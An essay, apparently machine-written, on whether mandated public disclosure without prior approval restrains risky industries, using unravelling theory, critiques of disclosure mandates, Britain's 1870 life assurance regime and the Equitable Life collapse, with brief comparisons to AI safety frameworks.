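# Whether published disclosure without prior approval can restrain risky industries

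## How publication is supposed to restrain a firm that needs no permission

Disclosure regulation leaves a decision to the firm but requires it to publish specified facts about its condition or conduct. An insurer chooses its own prices, and a factory its own safety equipment, but each must file a statement in a prescribed form that outsiders can read, usually called a published return. British life insurers began to file such returns under an Act of 1870, in a regime known in Britain as "freedom with publicity". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces American mandates to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Later mandates cover the fuel economy of cars and the death rates of hospitals. Developers of advanced AI now publish safety frameworks and "system cards" that report the tests on a new model.

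### The alternatives

Under prior approval, a firm may not start an activity or sell a product until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under continuous supervision, a firm already in business makes its own decisions, but officials keep watching and can order changes, as when a bank examiner reads the loan files and tells the bank to hold more capital. Liability after harm involves no official until something goes wrong. If a boiler explodes, the injured sue and the owner pays. Disclosure regulation in its plain form looks milder than any of these. A carmaker measures a model's fuel economy, reports the result to the Environmental Protection Agency, and may sell an inefficient car if anyone will buy it.

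Each method relies on a different person's knowledge at a different time. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on AI policy, that prior approval and detailed rules require officials to know early on which precautions work. Liability lets the firm choose its precautions and a court judge them later, on a fuller record, but only after somebody has been harmed. Disclosure leaves the judgement to readers. Dranove and Jin note that it bars nobody from the market but may drive out poor sellers if customers avoid them.

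In practice the methods mix. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as tools for AI and finds the textbook categories malleable. If an official may reject a firm's return and stop the firm trading until it files a better one, the duty to file is close to a licence.

### Six routes from a published fact to a safer firm

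A disclosure restrains a firm only if someone reads it and then does something that hurts the firm or that its managers fear.

Most people think of customers as the readers of disclosures. Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows. A diner can understand a letter grade, can walk to the restaurant next door, and is the person who would get food poisoning. Those three conditions rarely hold together. Someone who learns at sixty that his life insurer is weak may understand the news perfectly but be unable to leave without a heavy loss. Even for restaurants, the evidence is mixed. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) contrasts a study by Jin and Leslie, who credited the Los Angeles grades with a 20% fall in food-borne illness, with later work by Ho, who found no health benefit from similar schemes in San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's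 score in one year poorly predicted its scores at later inspections.

Investors and lenders read disclosures as part of their job and can act within hours, by selling or by asking for a higher rate of interest. They respond to dangers that threaten the firm's profits. A bank that lends to a chemical company will worry about an explosion that could bankrupt the borrower, but has much less reason to worry about slow pollution for which the company will never pay. Many investors also rely on rating agencies to read the disclosures for them. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a motive to be generous.

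Firms may compete on safety once buyers can compare their records. This requires a common measure of safety, buyers willing to pay for a better score, and firms willing to compete on it. Dranove and Jin cite a model by Board in which two competitors both choose not to disclose, even though disclosure is free, because comparison would intensify price competition between them.

Journalists and courts can act for people who never open a return. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* did lasting damage to the Chevrolet Corvair. No disclosure law produced the book, but it shows what one expert reader with a large audience can do. Press coverage restrains a firm only if the public can punish it or the firm dislikes embarrassment. Courts need both a law that gives injured people a claim and a statement specific enough to test against the facts. Where both exist, a published return is useful evidence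 of what the firm knew and when.

A regulator without the power to approve products can still use disclosures to learn where to look for problems. A 2000 US law led to mandatory disclosure of cars' rollover risk, and Dranove and Jin credit that disclosure with fostering minimum performance standards in 2005. But the agency needs staff who can interpret the disclosures and some power to act on them. Guha and colleagues treat this as a serious obstacle in AI, where an agency needs technical expertise even to decide which facts to ask for, let alone to verify them.

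The last way publication can restrain a firm is by informing its own managers. Managers who must report a number have to collect it, and may find that it is worse than they had assumed. This works only if they did not already know and somebody senior cares about the result. But a company that must publish whatever it finds, and can choose how hard to look, has a reason to look less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A rule that relies on this effect therefore has to compel measurement as well as publication. Even then, managers may improve what they have to report and put less effort into the rest.

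### Why silence ought to look like bad news

According to an argument known as unravelling, safe firms would publish all this without any law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman holds several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them, and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot misreport.

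Suppose three firms sell the same product at three levels of safety. A buyer who knew how safe each one was would pay £90 for the safest, £60 for the middle one and £30 for the least safe. Buyers know this range but cannot tell which firm is which, so if no firm discloses its safety level, they offer each firm the average, £60.

While all three firms stay silent, the safest one sells for £30 less than its product is worth. It therefore publishes its test results and collects £90. Buyers now know that the two silent firms are the middling one and the worst one, so they will pay either firm only the average, £45. The middling firm can get £60 by publishing, so it publishes too. Buyers can then tell that the remaining silent firm is the worst, and it gets £30 whether it publishes or not. Milgrom calls the buyer's stance at the end of this process "extreme skepticism". A buyer who can tell that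 a seller is withholding something assumes the worst, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

If markets worked that way, compulsory disclosure would be a waste of money, as Dranove and Jin point out. They list eight assumptions behind this result, several of them strong. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If testing and publishing cost £20 a sale, the safest firm still publishes, because it clears £70 by publishing and £60 by staying silent. The middling firm would clear only £40 by publishing, against £45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does the worst firm. Three other failures matter more for dangerous industries.

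This argument works only if the salesman cannot misreport, which Milgrom suggests a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might ensure. If nobody can check a statement, the least safe firm can publish the same claims as the safest, so sensible buyers discount them all and every firm is back at £60. Another problem is that some firms may never have tested their product. They have an honest reason for silence, so a firm with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

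Readers must also notice when a firm discloses nothing and consider why. If buyers keep paying £60 for anything without a label, the least safe firm collects £60 for a product worth £30 to them, and the middling firm gains nothing by disclosing. The evidence suggests that many buyers do behave like this. Bubb cites research by Brown and colleagues showing that audiences tend to overestimate the quality of films that studios withhold from critics before release. He finds Mathios's study of salad dressing even more convincing. Before a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory, producers usually labelled low-fat dressings but not high-fat ones, and the unlabelled dressings varied a good deal in fat. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the labels appeared. Under full unravelling, only the fattiest dressings would have lacked labels beforehand, and shoppers would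 have learned nothing new from compulsory labels.

A further problem is harm to third parties. In the example, buyers pay more for safety because they bear the danger themselves. Suppose instead that the danger is an explosion that would kill people living beside the factory, while the customers live in another town and pay the same for all three firms' goods. The safest firm then gains nothing by publishing, and the most dangerous firm loses nothing whether it stays silent or discloses everything. Weil and Arnold make this point with climate change, where the science has been reasonably clear for decades but has not aligned the interests of fossil fuel companies with everyone else's. Their remedy is to put a price on the harm, through a carbon tax or liability. They were arguing for liability for AI developers, but one can accept the problem they describe without accepting that remedy.

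A legal mandate to disclose fixes some of these failures better than others. It works well against silence that would go unnoticed, because the firm is no longer allowed to stay silent. It does nothing about false statements unless somebody also checks them. For third parties, it can at most give information to journalists, courts and officials, who then need some way to pressure the firm.

### Do people read any of it?

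The best-known attack on mandated disclosure as a whole comes from two American law professors. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and surveyed the research on whether such mandates work. They concluded that the mandates chronically fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

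Bad drafting is only a small part of their explanation. They argue that people do not want to make most of the decisions that disclosures are meant to inform. In one survey they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information about their treatment and 33 on wanting to decide it themselves. Novices also lack the experience that tells an expert which facts matter. And as disclosures accumulate, each new one takes attention from the others; by their count, a typical mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents. They think disclosure can also do harm, because a lawmaker who has passed a disclosure rule may feel excused from passing a better one, and a firm that has handed over the correct form may find it easier to defend an oppressive contract in court. They make an exception for very simple information in a familiar setting, such as the restaurant grades.

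Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipate the objection that lawmakers write many disclosures for experts, whose reading protects everyone else. They answer that expert readers are rare and that firms can give them good terms that other customers don't get. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration, but only if they found the clause and wrote in within 30 days. Consumer watchdogs get their information anyway, often by testing products themselves.

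These answers are strong for loans and cable contracts but much weaker for an insurer's finances or the state of a chemical plant. An insurer's solvency is the same for all its policyholders, whether or not they read its accounts. A watchdog cannot buy and test a balance sheet as it could a consumer product, and without a compulsory return it may have nothing to examine. The objection therefore mainly weakens the case that disclosure works through customers. It leaves the case for lenders, the press, courts and regulators largely intact, provided those readers have a reason to care about the people at risk.

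Bubb, reviewing the book that grew out of the article, accepts much of the critique but rejects the presumption against disclosure based on it. A disclosure can work even if people do not fully understand it. Bollinger and colleagues found that posted calorie counts cut the calories in an average Starbucks purchase by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve. Bubb adds that where officials know which choice is right, a direct rule will often work better than a clever label. He also contrasts the book with work by Fung, Graham and Weil, who examined eight disclosure policies and judged six moderately or highly effective. He doubts that three-quarters of all such policies succeed, and a selection of eight could hardly show that they do. It is sensible to ask of each rule who reads the disclosure and what they can do in response.

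### False, missing, and compliant but misleading

Even an expert reader depends on what the firm discloses, and disclosure can fail in three ways. Suppose a hospital must publish the death rate of its heart patients. If twelve died and it reports eight, the disclosure is false. If it leaves the entry blank, or never counted the deaths, the disclosure is missing. The third failure is nominal compliance, which means meeting the wording of a reporting rule while leaving readers with a false picture. For example, the hospital might count correctly and report on time but start turning away the sickest patients, so that its death rate falls and readers wrongly conclude that its surgeons have improved. Dranove and Jin cite research in which hospital report cards encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients.

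A firm can comply in name only without anyone distorting a measurement. For example, a bond issuer can approach several rating agencies and publish only the most favourable rating. Even if each agency's estimate is unbiased, the published ratings will be too high on average because the lower ones are withheld.

Each of the three faults is detected differently. Catching a false figure requires access to the underlying records. Anybody with a list of what the firm had to disclose can spot a missing figure, provided the rule was specific enough to produce such a list. A compliant but misleading return can pass both checks, and exposing it takes a reader who knows what the figure is for and how a firm might improve it without improving anything else.

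A disclosure law can fail because the facts it demands do not serve its aim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "specification gap". For example, a Californian statute requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data include personal information. A truthful "yes" does not tell a person whether her own records are included. She cannot settle the matter by questioning the model either, because it may have absorbed a document without ever reproducing it. A stricter check on the developer's honesty would not help her, since the developer has already answered the statute's question truthfully.

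## British life assurance from 1870: freedom in exchange for published accounts

A life insurer takes money today for a promise that may not fall due for forty years. Until then, a doomed insurer and a sound one look much alike, since both collect premiums and pay the few early claims. A new insurer can look especially rich because most of its policyholders are young and hardly any have died. Woods (2016), in *Embarking on a new voyage?*, a Bank of England lecture on the history of insurance regulation, adds that the managers of a struggling insurer have a motive to gamble on risky investments or to bring in cash by selling new policies too cheaply.

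Parliament first tried disclosure in 1844. Frauds such as the Independent West Middlesex had made insurance offices notorious, and Dickens and Thackeray both put sham insurers into novels. Rawlings (2018), in *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, points out that the Joint Stock Companies Act of that year and its successors imposed duties such as registering the company and holding shareholder meetings, although historians often describe the Act as a victory for free markets because it made companies easier to form. The Act also required companies to send a balance sheet to a registrar, but it set no form for the balance sheet and exempted companies founded before 1844. No official pursued companies that sent a useless balance sheet or none at all.

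A Commons select committee investigated the life offices in 1853. Its report includes the case of a man who launched an office under a changed name to hide a criminal conviction, though the committee still called the offices "those useful institutions". In 1856 Parliament repealed the 1844 Act for companies in general, but it revived the Act for insurers a year later, so the life offices continued under rules that had already failed. By Woods's count, 170 of the 219 insurers founded between 1843 and 1870 had disappeared by 1870.

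### The collapse of the Albert

In August 1869 the Albert Life Assurance Company stopped payment. It had grown by taking over smaller offices, some of which had already changed hands. Times Fire, for example, had acquired the Beacon and then sold it to the Albert. Each purchase brought in premiums, but the Albert also had to pay the claims of people it had never examined. Woods blames the takeovers, heavy expenses, premiums that were too low and unexpectedly many customers cashing in their policies.

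Many people had suspected for years that the Albert was insolvent. It failed only when it ran out of cash for current claims, because the law offered no way to stop it sooner. A court could wind up a company that could not pay its debts, but a policy on a living person was not yet a debt. Petitioners who tried in 1869 to close the European, another large office formed from smaller ones, met this obstacle.

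According to The Spectator, a weekly magazine, 22,800 people had put their savings into the Albert, and they had received its accounts all along. An actuary, a specialist in the mathematics of insurance, would have seen £8 million of liabilities against £600,000 invested and expected a crash. Most policyholders thought £600,000 was plenty. The comparison is rough, because if the £8 million was simply the total of the sums assured, future premiums would have met part of it. The magazine also wanted the state to take over life insurance, so it had reason to make policyholders look helpless. But a layman could not learn from the accounts how large the fund ought to be, and a law that merely demanded more accounts would not have helped him.

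### The bargain of 1870

In 1870 the MP Stephen Cave brought in a bill without waiting for the government to draft one. The *Life Assurance Companies Act 1870* became law that August. It left insurers free to choose their prices, their investments and how they valued their promises, and in exchange it specified what they had to publish.

Every year an office had to prepare a revenue account and a balance sheet in forms printed at the back of the Act. New offices also had to have an actuary investigate their finances every five years, and existing offices every ten. They then had to publish an abstract of his report and a statement of their life business. The chairman, two directors and the principal officer signed the documents. The office had to send them to the Board of Trade within nine months and give a printed copy to any shareholder or policyholder who asked.

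Other clauses went beyond publication. A new company that also sold other insurance, such as fire cover, had to keep its life fund separate so that it could not be used to pay those other claims. Offices could no longer merge or transfer their life business without a court's approval, and the court had to refuse if holders of a tenth of the sums assured objected. Policyholders could also ask a court to wind up an office that could pay its current debts but not its future claims, which closed the gap in the law that had protected the Albert.

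Finally, every new company had to deposit £20,000 with the Court of Chancery before the registrar could incorporate it. Woods puts that at about £2 million in today's money. The company got the deposit back once its life fund reached £40,000. Rawlings notes that foreign insurers whose life funds already exceeded that amount had to pay the deposit and then immediately reclaim it.

The Commons debated these terms in committee on 29 June 1870, resuming work begun in March. Hansard's record of the debate, *Committee Progress 2nd March*, shows members' distrust of the deposit as a safeguard. Synan objected that £40,000 of premiums proved nothing, since an office could collect that much from people in poor health. Cave replied that he intended the deposit only as a proof of good faith, to stop promoters forming companies merely to sell them. He said the Albert itself could have paid it at any moment.

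Members also debated which actuaries the public could trust. Bowring wanted the valuation done by a professional actuary of at least seven years' standing. Cave answered that anybody could call himself a professional actuary, and that the Institute of Actuaries had no charter and set no entrance examination. Another member recalled fifty companies in liquidation whose actuaries, he believed, had all belonged to the Institute. The Act therefore required an actuary but did not define the term, though an actuary who made a false return faced a £50 penalty.

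A member named Shaw proposed the most ambitious amendment, under which the Board of Trade would appoint an independent auditor with access to an insurer's books and the right to question its staff. Cave said that a proper audit could take eighteen months and that the Board had no auditors. The government's spokesman, Shaw Lefevre, feared that the state would have to make good the losses if its auditor made a mistake. Shaw withdrew the amendment, so readers of the accounts would have to rely on the insurer's own figures, valued by an actuary it had chosen.

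### Restating an insurer's accounts

An insurer's valuation basis is the set of assumptions, such as the interest rate and mortality table, that it uses to calculate its present liability for promised future payments. The Act did not prescribe a basis, but it required each insurer to state the one it had used.

An office that must pay £1,000 in exactly thirty years, and will receive no more premiums for it, needs about £412 today if its investments earn 3% a year (£1,000 divided by 1.03 thirty times over). At 5% it needs only about £231. With the same promise and the same £300 in assets, the office can report a shortfall of £112 by assuming 3%, or a surplus of £69 by assuming 5%.

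Someone who reads only "liability, £231" cannot tell whether the insurer is safe. If the return also gives the 5% rate and the thirty-year term, he can work back to the £1,000 and recalculate the liability at 3%. For a real insurer with thousands of policies, he must also allow for deaths and future premiums, which takes training. He doesn't need the insurer's consent or access to its books.

Malcolm and Hamilton, two assistant secretaries at the Board of Trade, made the first large use of the returns. They reported on Britain's 125 life companies in 1874, and The Spectator summarised their findings that August. They calculated that the companies together had been earning about 4.43% on their investments. A company that assumed a higher return was counting on luck, and assuming even 4% called for "great hesitation", since loans go bad and investments can fall in value.

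The second assumption was the mortality table. The third was how much of its future premiums an office could count towards claims. This was less obvious, but Malcolm and Hamilton considered it the most important. Premiums also have to cover the agent's commission and the office's running costs, so an office should not count all of them towards claims. If £4 of a yearly premium goes on expenses, thirty such payments are worth about £78 today at 3%. An office that counts them towards claims understates its liability by that amount.

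Malcolm and Hamilton had received returns that did this. Some offices had even declared the present value of future commission and profit as current profit. Malcolm and Hamilton estimated that the wrong mortality table could make a reserve about a tenth too small, too high an interest rate could make it almost a thirteenth too small, and spending too much of the premium could cut it by a quarter. Interest matters less here than in the £1,000 example because a higher rate reduces the present value of future premiums as well as that of claims. An office that made all three errors might keep £600,000 against its policies and distribute £400,000 as profit, while an office with identical business that made none of them would keep the full £1,000,000.

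Their appendix listed every company and showed how much of its premium income went on expenses and profits. A customer who could not follow a valuation could still see that one office spent a shilling of each pound and another spent the whole pound. According to The Spectator, an ordinary man could now choose an office intelligently for the first time. He could do so because two civil servants had already read the returns, which the Act did not require anyone to do.

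### Letters from the Board of Trade

The Board had little power over an office whose accounts looked bad. It sent back returns that presented future expenses and commission as profit, calling them "manifestly incorrect and misleading", and asked for new ones. It accepted, with misgivings, returns that counted as profit only part of the money set aside for expenses, on the theory that a wasteful office might become thriftier. A third group of offices had plainly drawn on their future profits, but the Board could do nothing about them because they had filled in the forms correctly.

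An amending Act of 1872 let the Board publish its correspondence with a company alongside accounts it thought fell short of the law. The Board also wrote privately to directors whose reserves looked too small, so that they could never claim to have signed in ignorance. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Blake v the Albion Life Assurance*, such letters persuaded the Albion's directors in 1873 to withdraw a bonus they had already decided to pay. This is good evidence that the letters changed conduct, since the money stayed in the fund and the reason is on record.

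The Albion case is weaker evidence for publicity. The Board had been reading the Albion's accounts as an informal supervisor, and the directors responded to the Board rather than to customers. Hansard records that in April 1878 a member complained that the accounts had appeared in the Board's annual volume in 1873 and for four years afterwards "without note or comment". Someone thinking of buying an Albion policy in 1876 would have found the accounts in print but no warning that officials had doubted them.

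### Far fewer new companies

The clearest change after 1870 was a fall in the number of new companies. Promoters founded 219 insurers between 1843 and 1870, about eight a year, though some may not have sold life policies. In the first thirteen years of the Act they founded six in total, according to a Victorian count by Walford that Rawlings cites.

Publication may also have made the existing offices more careful, because the published interest rate was a simple figure they could advertise. An agent for an office that valued its policies at 3% could point to a rival that needed 4% to look solvent. But this kind of competition can disadvantage current policyholders, because an office that keeps more than it needs pays them smaller bonuses and leaves the money to later ones.

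A fall in the number of failures would not be enough to prove that published accounts restrained insurers. More than three-quarters of the insurers founded between 1843 and 1870 had disappeared by the end of that period, so new companies were fragile. At the old rate, about a hundred more would have been founded in the next thirteen years, but only six were. A law that kept new companies out would have reduced failures even if nobody had read the accounts.

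The deposit is the obvious explanation, and Woods credits it with curbing the influx of new companies. In *Freedom with Publicity*, a history of the British regime, Booth (2007) thinks the rules probably impeded entry, especially by mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders. A mutual has no shareholders to put up £20,000 before it sells its first policy. When the Commons gave existing offices the easier timetable for valuations, one member warned of a similar effect. He said nobody had founded a bank in Scotland since an earlier law treated new banks more harshly than old ones. Rawlings attributes both the barrier and the new duties to fierce divisions within the insurance industry. Established offices had an interest in rules that their future rivals would find harder to meet.

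Other changes would also have reduced closures, even if nobody had read the published accounts. Many weak offices had already failed by 1870, leaving a stronger group behind. Before the Act, a company often closed by selling itself to another, but afterwards a court had to approve the sale. Some closures after 1870 may also have been a benefit of the Act, if a bad valuation persuaded the directors of a hopeless office to close it early, but a count of closures does not separate these cases from collapses.

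The years after 1870 were also good for life assurance. *British Life Assurance, 1914–1918*, a later survey of the industry, gives figures for one class of policy that imply total sums assured rose from about £300 million in 1870 to about £855 million in 1914. According to the survey, general conditions would have produced much of this growth anyway, but the Act deserves some credit. Because so many things changed at once, it is hard to say how much of any gain in safety came from publication.

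### The American alternative

Several American states had chosen official supervision instead. Massachusetts and New York set the valuation basis. Their officials checked whether each insurer's reserve met it and could act against insurers whose reserves fell short. Woods notes that by 1917, when Britain's government appointed its first insurance actuary, New York's insurance department had 179 staff.

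Under the American method, officials see the accounts of every office and can demand more information, and a common basis makes the results easy to compare. The method therefore does not depend on policyholders reading anything. An office like the Albert would have found it much harder to keep trading for years with a reserve that no competent person believed in.

British actuaries debated the American system in their journal for decades and generally preferred their own. They had a professional interest in it, because freedom of valuation left the judgement to them, but some of their worries were sound. If an official rate of 4% applied to everyone, each office would value the £1,000 due in thirty years at £308. An office that could earn only 3% would need £412, so it could pass the official test while £104 short. Publishing the basis at least encourages readers to ask whether it suits that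 office, whereas state approval may discourage them.

During the debate on the 1870 bill, one member also worried that extra precautions would only make directors feel less responsible, and another said that the best security for insurers was "perpetual watchfulness". In the United States, many supervised life companies failed in the depression of the 1870s, and in 1905 New York's Armstrong investigation found that large supervised insurers had spent policyholders' money on extravagant salaries and political contributions. A defender of supervision could answer that New York then had officials with powers to act on the findings, whereas nobody in Britain could have ordered an insurer to stop such spending.

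### Libel, and the cost of going to court

Disclosure also works only if someone is willing to say publicly what the figures mean. The Spectator claimed in 1869 that a hundred actuaries in London could have given a rough idea of any company's danger, but that one who did so would be ruined, along with the newspaper that printed his warning. The exposure of the West Middlesex around 1840 had led to eight libel actions, and under English law a critic who called an office insolvent had to prove it. The specialist insurance newspapers had another reason to be tactful, because at first they depended on the offices' advertising. Woods finds that many of them became more critical as companies began to fail.

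The 1870 Act gave critics evidence but did not settle which conclusions they could safely publish. A journalist could report that an office assumed 5%, but if he called the office insolvent, he might have to persuade a jury that 5% was too much. The Board of Trade's letters were useful here because papers printed by order of Parliament were protected from libel suits. If the Board had commented on the Albion's accounts when it first doubted them, newspapers could have quoted its comments safely.

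If an insolvent life office kept trading and filed inadequate returns, an expert might notice the inadequacy, but that would not close the office. A policyholder could ask a court to wind it up only after offering security for the legal costs and showing that he had a case, and the best evidence was in the company's own books. Most policyholders would have had neither the money nor the knowledge to do this. Poor returns therefore weakened both of the rights the regime had given outsiders, the right to read a company's accounts and the right to sue.

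### From publicity to permission

Parliament added official powers slowly, and for a long time mainly because of trouble in other kinds of insurance. The Assurance Companies Act 1909 replaced the 1870 Act and also covered fire, accident and employers' liability insurers, among others. *British Life Assurance, 1914-1918* describes the new Act's changes for life offices as matters of detail. One such change, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book, required every assurance company to "deposit and keep deposited" the required sum, whereas the 1870 Act had returned the deposit to companies that grew.

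An Act of 1933 let the Board of Trade ask a court to wind up an insolvent insurer, so court action no longer depended on a policyholder with money for lawyers. In 1946 Parliament replaced the deposit with a minimum of £50,000 in paid-up capital. It also introduced a solvency margin for general insurers, which required their assets to exceed their liabilities by a set amount. After the motor insurer Fire, Auto and Marine collapsed, the Companies Act 1967 required new insurers to obtain the Board's authorisation before starting business, and the Board could refuse if it judged the managers unfit. The Policyholders Protection Act 1975 made surviving insurers pay towards the losses of a failed company's customers, which gave sound insurers a direct reason to want weak ones stopped early.

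Historians date the end of freedom with publicity differently. Booth describes the liberal framework as breaking down in steps from 1946, while Woods dates the start of an era of supervision to the 1970s. The date depends on which freedom is meant. Insurers needed permission to open from 1967, but the 1946 solvency margin did not apply to life business, and life offices kept wide discretion over their valuations for much longer. The duty to publish remained in force through all these changes, and Equitable Life was still filing returns under it when it ran into trouble at the end of the century.

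## Equitable Life: returns that met the solvency rules while the company weakened

The Equitable Life Assurance Society, founded in 1762, had about 1.5 million policyholders by the end of the twentieth century. Its returns ran to about 400 pages a year and showed more assets than the law required. Anyone could read them at Companies House, the public registry. In December 2000 Equitable stopped taking new customers, and the following July it cut the value of its policies.

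HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009) describes the regime of those years as still "freedom with publicity". But by then officials also had to examine the returns and had some power to intervene for policyholders.

### Guaranteed and terminal bonuses

Most of Equitable's policies were with-profits pensions. Customers paid premiums into a common fund, and Equitable shared out the investment gains as bonuses. Each year it added a bonus to the guaranteed sum. It decided a second, terminal bonus only when a customer retired. The terminal bonus let an insurer invest in shares without committing itself decades ahead, because it could pay a smaller one if the market fell.

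Customers nevertheless had good reason to count on the terminal bonus. *Equitable Life U.K.* (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016) points out that Equitable sent each customer a yearly statement of the policy's value that included the terminal bonus to date without showing it separately. The solvency rules did not require Equitable to count the terminal bonus as a liability.

A life insurer with assets of 100 might have guaranteed its policyholders 92 and led them, through its statements, to expect another 20 in terminal bonus. If the law requires a solvency margin of 4, the insurer passes easily because its assets exceed its guaranteed liabilities by 8. But its assets are 12 short of the 112 its policyholders expect.

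The office could still keep every guarantee by paying smaller terminal bonuses. According to Kay (2008), in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, Equitable reasoned that this protected it. But the office loses that protection if it keeps paying retiring customers the full amount. Suppose half the policyholders leave with the full value shown on their statements, 46 in guarantees and 10 in terminal bonus. They take 56 and leave 44 for the other half, whose guarantees alone come to 46, so the office is insolvent even though it has paid nobody more than they expected.

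At the end of 2000, Equitable had £25.8 billion to meet the £28.9 billion of policy values it had reported to its customers. The shortfall was almost exactly the same proportion as in the invented office. Penrose (2004), in his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* for the government, estimated that excessive bonuses had cost the fund £1.8 billion by the end of 2000, as maturing policies took out more than their share. The Treasury minister Ruth Kelly presented his findings, including this estimate, to the Commons (Hansard, 2004).

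### The annuity guarantees

An annuity pays an income for life in exchange for a lump sum. From the late 1950s until 1988, Equitable sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate, which typically entitled customers to £10 a year for every £100 in their fund. It charged nothing extra for the guarantee. Customers had little use for the guarantee while the market offered better rates. In the 1990s, however, interest rates fell and people were living longer, so market annuities came to pay less than the guaranteed ones.

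The first chapter of Penrose's report, *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, reproduces an example that Equitable's actuary, Chris Headdon, sent to the directors in 1998. A man retires with £80,000 of guaranteed money and £20,000 of terminal bonus. His policy guarantees a rate of 10%, while the market rate is 9%. If he could apply the guaranteed rate to the whole £100,000, he would receive £10,000 a year. An annuity of that size costs about £111,000 at the market rate, so Equitable would have to find the extra £11,000 elsewhere.

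Equitable avoided this cost by cutting the policyholder's terminal bonus to £10,000. He then received 10% of £90,000, or £9,000 a year, the same as he would have got with no guarantee. The directors adopted this policy in 1993, believing that their discretion over terminal bonuses allowed it. That year a staff actuary, Andrew Soundy, warned that people might think the approach underhand, but he could not persuade his seniors.

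The test case involved a policyholder, Alan Hyman. The High Court sided with Equitable in September 1999, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in January 2000. In July, the House of Lords ruled that Equitable could not pay customers smaller terminal bonuses because they used their guarantees. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to Equitable's liabilities.

Penrose remarked that claims of £1.5 billion should not, on the face of it, have brought down a society with funds of £32 billion. But Equitable had hardly any spare money, because its policy was to distribute its profits to current policyholders rather than hold some back for bad years. As a mutual, it also had no shareholders who could put in more capital. It offered itself for sale, found no buyer and closed to new business on 8 December 2000.

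### Four entries that improved the figures

Baranoff and O'Brien reproduce the main solvency figures from Equitable's returns for the last year before the company reported any liability for the guarantees and for the year of the Lords' ruling.

| £ million | End of 1997 | End of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 23,827 | 34,257 |
| Future profits counted as an asset | 371 | 1,000 |
| Liabilities | 22,076 | 33,625 |
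| Minimum capital required | 845 | 1,221 |
| Left over | 1,277 | 411 |
| Annuity guarantees, net of reinsurance (included in liabilities) | 0 | 1,823 |

Equitable passed the test in both years, but the second line of the table was money it had not yet earned. An insurer expects its existing policies to produce a surplus in later years, and the rules allowed it to count some of that surplus in advance. Two Board of Trade officials had objected to a similar practice in the returns they studied in 1874. By the 1990s it was a permitted entry with its own line, so a careful reader could subtract it. Without it, the £411 million left over in 2000 becomes a shortfall of £589 million.

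The quasi-zillmer adjustment was harder to see. An insurer spends heavily on selling a pension and recovers the cost over the life of the policy. An ordinary zillmer adjustment reduces the reported liability to allow for selling costs not yet recovered. If an insurer has a liability of £1,000 to a customer and still expects to recover £40 of selling costs from her policy, it reports £960. Equitable used its own variant from 1992 to 2000. In the passages that Kelly quoted, Penrose found that this was "not a legitimate device" under the regulations, and that Equitable never clearly explained it to the Government Actuary's Department, whose actuaries checked the returns for the regulator. Readers who did not know about the adjustment could not correct for it.

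Equitable also reported no liability for its annuity guarantees until its return for 1998, arguing that they cost nothing because it recovered any cost from the terminal bonus. Headdon's example shows why this was wrong even if Equitable won in court. Suppose the market rate falls to 7.5%. The man's £100,000 then buys him £7,500 a year, but the guarantee on his £80,000 entitles him to £8,000. An income of £8,000 costs about £106,700, so Equitable would be about £6,700 short even after cancelling his whole terminal bonus and spending the full £100,000.

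In September 1998 Headdon told the directors that he expected to reserve about £100 million for the cost of the guaranteed rates. He estimated that applying those rates to customers' full funds would cost up to £1.5 billion. The regulators pressed for a larger reserve, and the 1998 return showed a liability of £1,593 million before reinsurance.

Equitable failed to reserve for the guarantees, but it is less clear whether it also concealed them. Penrose found that its references to them did not properly disclose their nature and extent to the regulators. Ann Abraham, who investigated complaints of maladministration by public bodies as Parliamentary Ombudsman, spent four years on the case. *Equitable Life* (Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, 2008), her summary, states that the company had fully disclosed the guarantees' nature and extent in its earlier returns. The two findings may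 concern different years. If Abraham is right, the regulators had the facts and failed to use them.

Equitable then roughly halved the new liability through reinsurance, under which another insurer agrees to pay part of the claims. It deducted £809 million from the £1,593 million on the strength of a contract with an Irish reinsurer, leaving £784 million. Insurers can legitimately reduce their liabilities in this way if the cover is real. But this contract would not apply if Equitable changed its terminal bonus practice, which it would have to do if it lost the Hyman case, so the cover was likely to be unavailable when Equitable needed it.

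The regulators allowed Equitable to count the contract in its 1998 return before the parties had finalised it and without issuing the concession that the rules required. The Ombudsman found that the arrangement had "no economic substance at all".

The regulators did not know that Headdon had also written the reinsurer a side letter, which recorded that the contract would end without renegotiation if Equitable claimed more than £100 million. The letter came to light in 2001. Penrose concluded that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took over the supervision of insurers in 1999, would not have accepted that the contract provided as much security if it had known about the letter. He declined to comment on Headdon's intention or the letter's legal effect because these might have to be decided in other proceedings.

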